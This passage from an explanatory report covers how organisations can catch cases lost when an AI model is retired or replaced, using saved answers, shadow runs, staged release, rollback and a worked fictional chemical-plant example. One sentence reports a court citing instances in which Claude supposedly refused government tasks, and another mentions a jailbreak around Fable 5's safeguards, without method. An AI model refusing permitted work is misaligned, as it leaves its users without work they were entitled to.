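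Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day. At that rate, an error that affects one target in 1,000 would occur about once a day. By the rule of three, testers would have to check about 3,000 targets without finding an error to rule out one that frequent. The 25 people who tried out prompts are unlikely to have checked that many unless someone kept and graded their results.

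The Pentagon may also have gained coverage of cases that Claude didn't handle. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court cited instances in which Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic later resolved them. Michael also complained in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. A replacement without those terms can take on work that Claude's users had to do another way. No public source counts the gains or the losses, so how they compare is unknown.

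### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Users of Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had hours to prepare for losing them, compared with months under the Pentagon's order. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available to a limited group of users. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

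The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, described the jailbreak as narrow, and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, writing that Anthropic had taken steps with the government to address the risks.

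Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Customers had to decide whether to use one, and there is no public count of what they chose. The National Law Review advised companies to find every program that called the suspended models, including those that used an alias or a fallback setting. It told them to check, before rerouting work to another model, whether their validation procedures or a regulator required a review. It also told them to record when access stopped and which substitute they used. Without this record, a company that later discovers a missed case can't tell which model missed it.

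More than 100 selected organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to everyone on 1 July, 19 days after the order, but Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted US organisations.

The only publicly known effect on security work is that the National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. The article doesn't say what the agency could no longer do. Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to selected companies so that they could strengthen their defences before others had similar tools. A company that switched to Opus 4.8 for 19 days would have missed any software flaw that Mythos 5 would have found and Opus 4.8 did not. If Mythos 5 found the flaw in July instead, the harm depends on whether an attacker found it first.

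Fable 5 also came back changed. Anthropic said it had trained an improved safety classifier, a filter that blocks the behaviour at issue more than 99% of the time, according to the Coffman Chronicle newsletter *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration Drops AI Controls*. That figure doesn't measure how often the filter also blocks legitimate requests. A team that checks its own company's code for weaknesses sends requests that may look much like an attacker's, so it could lose cases it had covered on 11 June, even with the same model name in its settings. I think such a team had as much reason to run a paired comparison when Fable 5 returned as when it switched to Opus 4.8.

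### Routine retirements

Suppliers regularly retire AI models, whereas governments rarely ban them. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured how software developers respond to these retirements. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved a program off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each change comes with a date and a short message from the programmer. Kim matched 5,139 changes to the suppliers' published retirement notices, and 3,933 of these concerned models that had already been shut down.

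Two people then checked a sample of 300 changes by hand and judged only 62% to be real migrations. Many of the others updated a list of models or mentioned the model's name in passing. After correcting for this, Kim estimates that 82% of real migrations came after the model had shut down (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

The hand check suggests that about a third of all real migrations were clearly late repairs. This is a weaker claim than the one in Kim's abstract, which describes the late migrations as coming after the application had started failing. Of the 82% of migrations that were late, 40% repaired something that had stopped working, 45% were planned changes whose messages mentioned no breakage, and 14% only tidied up a list. Some of the planned changes may have been to programs that nobody was using at the time, and some programmers may not have mentioned the fault.

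These repairs were not quick, either. Of the changes made after a shutdown, 27% came within a month and 55% within three months.

#### Silent failures

When a program sends a request to a retired model, it gets back an error. Most programs contain code to handle errors, so that a brief network fault doesn't crash them. That code may show a warning, or it may replace the missing answer with an apology, an empty result or a default value, so that the program appears to be working.

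One app in Kim's sample identified dog breeds. After its model shut down, it answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Someone testing it on a golden retriever would have noticed nothing wrong. Another programmer wrote that a program's AI analysis had been failing silently for weeks. The two checkers found silent failures in 14 of 180 real migrations, or 8%. The true share could be higher, because programmers can't report failures they haven't noticed.

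Getting a dog's breed wrong does little harm. But if the fictional hospital's queue treats a missing answer as "no collapsed lung", then from the day of the shutdown it will miss every collapsed lung the old software would have flagged, and staff will see only that the queue has fewer flagged cases.

#### Testing the successor

Only 4.5% of the messages mention an evaluation or regression suite (a set of tests that a program must still pass after a change). This probably understates the testing, because programmers can try a new model by hand without saying so, and 11% of the changes added a line of checking code. In programs with retired models, 93% of the changes just replaced the old model's name with the new one, without adding or using a layer that makes models easier to swap.

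About 8% of the migrations with a named destination were to a different supplier, and another 16% added a second supplier. Most of the rest were to a newer model from the same supplier, usually the one it recommended. That choice needs testing too, because every switch between OpenAI models that Xu and Wu examined lost some questions.

Preparing for a switch didn't make it happen on time. A few programs already sent their requests through a layer of that kind, and 70% of their changes still came after the shutdown. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of changes were late both the first time and on later occasions. A bank's exit plan under the EU's finance rules could fail in the same way if it names an alternative supplier but nobody tracks the retirement date.

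Kim examined code rather than the models' answers, so the study can't show how many cases the new models lost. It also leaves out programs whose owners abandoned them or changed the model without naming it. Few of these open-source programs are likely to be safety-critical, and a hospital supplier may well be more careful. But the late share hardly varied with popularity, staying between 80% and 82% at every level once Kim excluded projects that mainly list or route models.

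### How much notice is enough?

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for models on general release, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for its main models and gives at least two weeks for previews. Here are six of the retirements that Kim studied:

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Changes found | Made after shutdown |
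|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim estimates that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60%. Much of that effect seems to come from the Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, which had a full year's notice. Developers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which Kim notes may have encouraged them to plan. Excluding the Assistants API, an average of 89% of developers were late for the six retirements with less than four months' notice, and 77% for the five with about six to eight months. Longer notice probably helps, but most developers in the sample were late even with half a year.

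Testing a replacement before the old model is withdrawn is harder in safety-critical work, because the tester has to collect cases. A hospital that sees 200 collapsed lungs a year would see about 33 in a 60-day notice period. A paired test with a 5-point margin needs about 310 cases if the two systems disagree on 10% of them. Collecting that many would take more than 18 months, so even a year's notice is too short for a hospital that starts when the notice arrives. A hospital that already has an archive of confirmed cases can run both systems on them in days, as long as the old one still works.

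| | Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Open-source programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Six months, and use continued for about seven | Hours | Mostly two months to a year |
| Testing known to the public | Security reviews; a trial with 25 users | None by customers; Anthropic tested its new filter | 4.5% of messages mention a test suite |
| Evidence left behind | Officials' and users' statements, but no scores | Dates, official letters and one reported loss of access | Dated code changes, some with descriptions of failures |
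| Lost cases counted | None | None | None |

The Pentagon had the best chance to count lost cases because it had months of notice, a working old system and expert users. Until at least July, customers who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could compare a substitute only with answers they had saved. The developers in Kim's study often had two months or more when both models worked, and could usually have compared them by doing little more than running the same requests on both.

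Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku shows that an organisation can do this during an ordinary retirement. In Kim's table, 86% of the changes away from that model came after the shutdown. But even Verint published only average changes in correctness, not a list of the questions the old model answered correctly and its replacement got wrong.

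## How can a switch be made so that lost cases are caught?

An organisation can't collect more answers from the old system once it is gone, so it has to start catching lost cases while that system still runs.

### Recording the old system's answers

The easiest step is to run the old system on an archive of cases and save every answer. An organisation can do this on the day a retirement notice arrives, before it has chosen a replacement. It should save scores as well as yes-or-no answers, so it can later work out what the old system would have flagged at another threshold. If the old system is a language model, it should answer each case several times. Establishing the right answers takes the most work, but experts can do that after the old system is gone.

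Everyday logs also matter. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that logs of AI agents include the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy, every tool call with its result, and any approval or takeover by a person. The prompt version is useful because someone may have edited the prompt in the week of the switch.

These records can answer some later questions. According to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, an intact record shows what the old system decided, and a record that includes the input, instructions and evidence also shows what the decision was based on. But no record shows what the system would have done with a case it never saw. If a doctor asks next year whether the old software would have flagged a new patient's X-ray, nobody will know. Using the replacement's result as the answer would assume that the two systems are equivalent.

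Saved explanations are weaker evidence than saved decisions. When the Llama models in the same paper answered each case three times, the wording of the reasons changed in 40 of 100 model-case pairs, but the decision changed in only 2 of those 40.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for ten years and logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require them to keep the model usable. A customer who has missed a model's shutdown date can check whether another host still offers it, because the dates can differ. Anthropic's own service dropped two Claude models in February 2026, but Google Cloud set later shutdown dates for both.

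### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new system processes live cases and logs its answers, but people see only the old system's answers. Hospitals often call this a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists uses for silent trials that include choosing thresholds and testing how the software fits into the workflow. Shadow running catches problems that tests on archived cases can miss, such as images from a new machine, slow responses and missing answers.

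A British hospital study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, at first hid its software's outputs from radiologists and clinicians. The hospital then used the results to configure the software and prepare its safety documents.

Someone still has to find out which answers were right. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial in which a children's hospital predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. Each patient's discharge showed the actual length of stay. If a system misses a collapsed lung, however, later events may never reveal the error. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 silent evaluations and found that far more of them reported technical measures such as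 the AUC than checked outputs against clinical findings on site. It found no formal guidelines for running such trials.

Staff can save effort by reviewing only the cases on which the two systems disagree, but a short trial still contains few serious cases. The fictional hospital sees about 50 collapsed lungs in three months. If the switch would lose 15% of them, staff should find seven or eight lost cases in a three-month shadow run. If it would lose 1%, there is a 60% chance that they would find none.

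Shadow running also can't show how people will react. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial can't directly establish savings in pathologists' workload or reporting time. Shadow running is even less informative for a system that takes actions, such as a machine controller. Once the new controller would have acted differently, the rest of the log shows only what followed from the old controller's action. Two programs can't move the same robot arm at once, so *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) runs the shadow version in a simulator.

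### Staged release

The next step is to let the new system handle a small share of real cases and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call this a canary release. It shows how staff respond to the new system, but some people now depend on its answers.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, propose setting limits for each group of cases before the release. A minor breach is logged, a more serious one halts the release or sends the affected group to a safer system, and the worst returns all cases to the old system. They tested their limits on 500 questions to one Qwen model run with different software and number formats, so the evidence doesn't cover a switch between models. The results do show why each group needs its own limit. In five common set-ups, the model's most likely first word changed on at most 1.8% of the questions. All the changes were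 among 39 questions where two words had been nearly tied, and in one set-up 23% of those 39 changed.

An organisation should fix its stopping rules in advance for two reasons. People who have invested months in a new system will find excuses for early failures. And if they test for a significant difference every day, they will eventually find one by chance, unless they use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated testing.

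A small release is a poor way to find rare misses. If the hospital sends a tenth of its X-rays to the new software, about 20 collapsed lungs a year will be among them. Correct diagnoses may also arrive late, by up to two years for interval cancers. The early stopping rules therefore have to use faster signals, such as missing outputs, a jump in alarms or disagreement with the old system, which can keep running in the background.

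Caution can also make results worse. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) simulated models that were retrained as their data changed, with a two-stage canary trial for every retrained model. When the score penalized retraining no more than a single wrong prediction, dropping the trial improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams, presumably because the trials delayed useful updates. But the score weights all errors equally, and a delay is easier to justify when one kind of miss can kill someone.

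### Rollback

If the new system breaches a limit, the organisation goes back to the old one, and it has to restore more than the model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats rollback as covering the whole configuration, including the steps that prepare the data. If the hospital brought back its old X-ray software but kept the new threshold, it would be running an untested combination. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the rollback itself before full release.

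A team can roll back a faulty change only after it notices the fault, and error messages are much easier to notice than slightly worse answers. In January 2026 a faulty deployment reduced Anthropic's serving capacity and users got errors. Service was normal again within about four hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026). An earlier fault made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, according to a company statement that Willison quotes.

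Even a switch that has been tested beforehand needs to be reversible. In April 2026, after weeks of internal tests had found no harm, Anthropic instructed its Claude models to keep their answers short. InfoQ (2026) reports that broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

Going back to the old system doesn't help patients the new one has already missed. To find them, the hospital should run the old software on every image from the trial period and have a radiologist look at the ones that only the old software flags. As Kim points out, a customer can keep using an outdated software library but not a retired hosted model. Once a hosted model is shut down, the organisation needs another tested system or enough people to do the work.

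### Covering the losses that testing found

The hospital already knows that its new software is better in the X-ray room and worse at the bedside. If it can keep the old software for bedside images, it will catch 62 collapsed lungs in the X-ray room and 26 at the bedside, for a total of 88 out of 100 instead of 80. But it would have to pay for two products, and it can use both only while the vendor supports the old software.

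It could also run both programs and act if either one raises an alarm. Suppose that each program wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 healthy chests, and that both flag the same 20. Suppose also that 30% of healthy X-rays come from the bedside machine, and that false alarms are as common among these as among the rest.

| Arrangement | Collapsed lungs flagged, of 100 | False alarms per 1,000 healthy chests |
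|---|---|---|
| New software only | 80 | 50 |
| New in X-ray room, old at bedside | 88 | 50 |
| New in X-ray room, either alarm at bedside | 91 | 59 |
| Either alarm everywhere | 95 | 80 |
| Alarm only if both agree | 65 | 20 |

In a year with 200 collapsed lungs and 20,000 healthy chests, acting on an alarm from either program everywhere would catch 30 more collapsed lungs than using the new software alone and cause 600 more false alarms, or 20 per extra catch. Acting on either alarm only at the bedside would catch 22 more and cause 180 more false alarms, or about eight per extra catch. Before paying for two programs, the hospital should check whether lowering the new program's alarm threshold would work as well.

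Real systems have a similar trade-off between catching more cancers and flagging more examinations. If BreastScreen Norway had acted on a score of 10 from either version of Transpara, it would have flagged 113 of the 200 interval cancers, compared with 89 or 90 using one version alone. It would also have flagged between 10.7% and 20.8% of all examinations, depending on how often both versions gave the same woman a 10.

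Sometimes several new systems have to share the old one's work. Claude 3 Haiku could process files and was available in every region that Verint served. None of the five finalists met both requirements, which is partly why Casey and colleagues ended up with two models. When the work is split this way, someone has to check every combination of task and region, because neither replacement may cover some of them.

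If no system handles a stratum well enough, people can take it over, as long as someone qualified is on duty at night. Narrowing the permitted use looks like the cheapest option, since the hospital just stops using the software on bedside images. That prevents staff from relying on a bad answer, but it doesn't replace the 26 detections the old software made on those images.

### Can one predict which answers a new version will get wrong?

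Sending the old system only the cases that the new one is about to lose would be more efficient. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, from August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested whether those cases can be identified. They studied five updates: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated a sixth, Llama 2 to 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. The tests covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP).

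Some of their warning signals come from one model:

- its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer
- the gap between its two leading options
- how widely it spreads its attention over the question

Others compare the two versions:

- how far apart their probabilities for the possible answers are
- how much less likely one version finds a text than the other does
- how far their probabilities for each next word differ
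- how much the internal representation of the text has moved

Sheng and Lu first predicted lost questions from the new model's confidence alone, then tested whether adding another signal improved the prediction on questions not used for fitting. Confidence was usually enough for multiple choice and the easier mathematics. On MATH, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the new answer improved the prediction in three of the five updates. Such comparisons helped most often on programming, where a model can assign high confidence to code that fails. No signal was best in every case, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

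The multiple-choice results are better than a user would get in practice. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's low confidence identified the ones it got wrong with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But a user doesn't know which questions the old model would get right. Over all the questions, the AUC for identifying lost cases fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. A new model is also unsure about questions that the old one got wrong, and sending those back to the old model doesn't help.

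Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three cases. Sending back a random 10% would have caught about 10% of the lost questions.

| Update and test | Lost questions | Caught by low confidence | Caught by comparing versions | Change in accuracy when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 45 | 18 | 12 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 26 | 4 | 8 | 0.0 |
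| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 17 | 0 | 5 | +1.8 |

In the first case, the comparison recovered 12 questions but lost about 16 that the new model had answered correctly. Only the last case showed a clear net gain, of three programming problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose them beforehand would probably do worse.

All of this works only if the old model remains available. Computing the comparison signals requires running the old model on every case, not just the risky tenth, and having access to both models' internals. The study covered only open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no reasoning phase, far smaller than the models most organisations now rent. In a safety-critical workflow, a known category of cases, such as bedside images, is a much firmer basis than these signals for sending cases elsewhere.

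### Training the new system to lose less

Besides penalising new errors, as Bansal and colleagues did, developers can have the new model learn from the old one. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on for the new language model. Where the adapted model predicted the wrong next word, training pulled it towards the old model's prediction, and elsewhere towards the new model's. This cut lost cases by up to 40%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses image classifiers that lose old cases as they learn new categories.

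In *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) kept both the old and new models and trained a gate that sets how much weight each gets. On small text classifiers, this reduced lost cases by an average of 62% with no loss of accuracy. If the old model can't stay online, the method can use the old model's stored answer to the most similar earlier case.

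A customer who rents a closed model can only ask the vendor whether it did any of this.

### One decision from start to finish

A chemical plant's control room receives about 2,000 alarms a day. Software marks each one as urgent or able to wait, and operators deal with the urgent ones first. The vendor will switch the software off in 180 days. (The plant and its numbers are fiction.)

The plant has three years of alarms on file, including 3,000 that engineers later confirmed as urgent. It runs the old software on all the alarms and saves the scores. Before testing the new software, the safety engineers choose three strata and a margin for each, with the tightest for gas. They also set a limit on false alarms. The old software wrongly marks 40 alarms a day as urgent, and the operators say they could cope with 55. The engineers then run the new software on the same alarms.

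| Stratum | Urgent alarms | Lost | Gained | Difference in points (95% interval) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and temperature | 1,200 | 18 | 42 | +2.0 (+0.7 to +3.3) | 3 | Pass |
| Pumps, valves and power | 800 | 20 | 28 | +1.0 (−0.7 to +2.7) | 5 | Pass |
| Gas detectors | 1,000 | 34 | 14 | −2.0 (−3.4 to −0.6) | 2 | Fail |
| All | 3,000 | 72 | 84 | +0.4 (−0.4 to +1.2) | | |

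The new software is slightly better overall but fails on gas. The engineers read the 34 lost gas alarms and find that 27 were slow leaks, where the reading rises gradually over an hour instead of jumping. Of the 120 slow leaks in the file, the old software caught 112 and the new one caught 87.

The vendor refuses to extend the old software. Lowering the new software's threshold for gas would recover only 10 of the 27 lost cases and raise false alarms from 42 a day to 90. So the engineers add a rule that sends an alarm straight to an operator if the gas reading has risen steadily for 20 minutes, regardless of the new software's output. On the old alarms, the rule and the new software together miss one of the 120 slow leaks. Across all gas alarms, 8 are now lost and 20 gained, which passes, and false alarms rise to 52 a day.

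But the engineers designed the rule on those same alarms, and the plant has only about 40 slow leaks a year. To get fresh evidence, they slowly release test gas at 60 detectors. The rule catches all 60, so its miss rate on such tests is probably below 5% (by the rule of three). The old software missed 6.7% of the slow leaks on file. This is encouraging but not proof, because real leaks may behave differently from test gas.

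A 60-day shadow run follows, with about 165 urgent alarms. That is too few to test the margins again, but the run exposes a different fault. The new software gives no answer during the nightly backup, and the control-room display files unanswered alarms under "can wait". The engineers change the default to "urgent".

For the following 60 days the new software runs the display while the old one works in the background. If only the old one marks an alarm as urgent, a supervisor sees it immediately, so the plant can count lost cases without leaving them unattended. It has written down two triggers for going back to the old software:

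- one lost slow leak
- six other lost alarms

If the new arrangement performs as it did on file, the first trigger has about a 5% chance of causing a needless reversal. The second has about a 4% chance, because the plant should expect two or three such losses in 60 days. If the true loss rate were three times as high, the second trigger would go off about 75% of the time.

The plant loses three alarms in the 60 days, none of them a slow leak, and keeps the new software. A month later the old software is no longer available and the plant can't switch back, so it replaces the first trigger with a new one. If anyone finds a missed slow leak, every gas alarm will go to the operators unsorted. They would then get about 150 alarms a day, and each shift would need an extra operator. The plant has already trained these extra operators.
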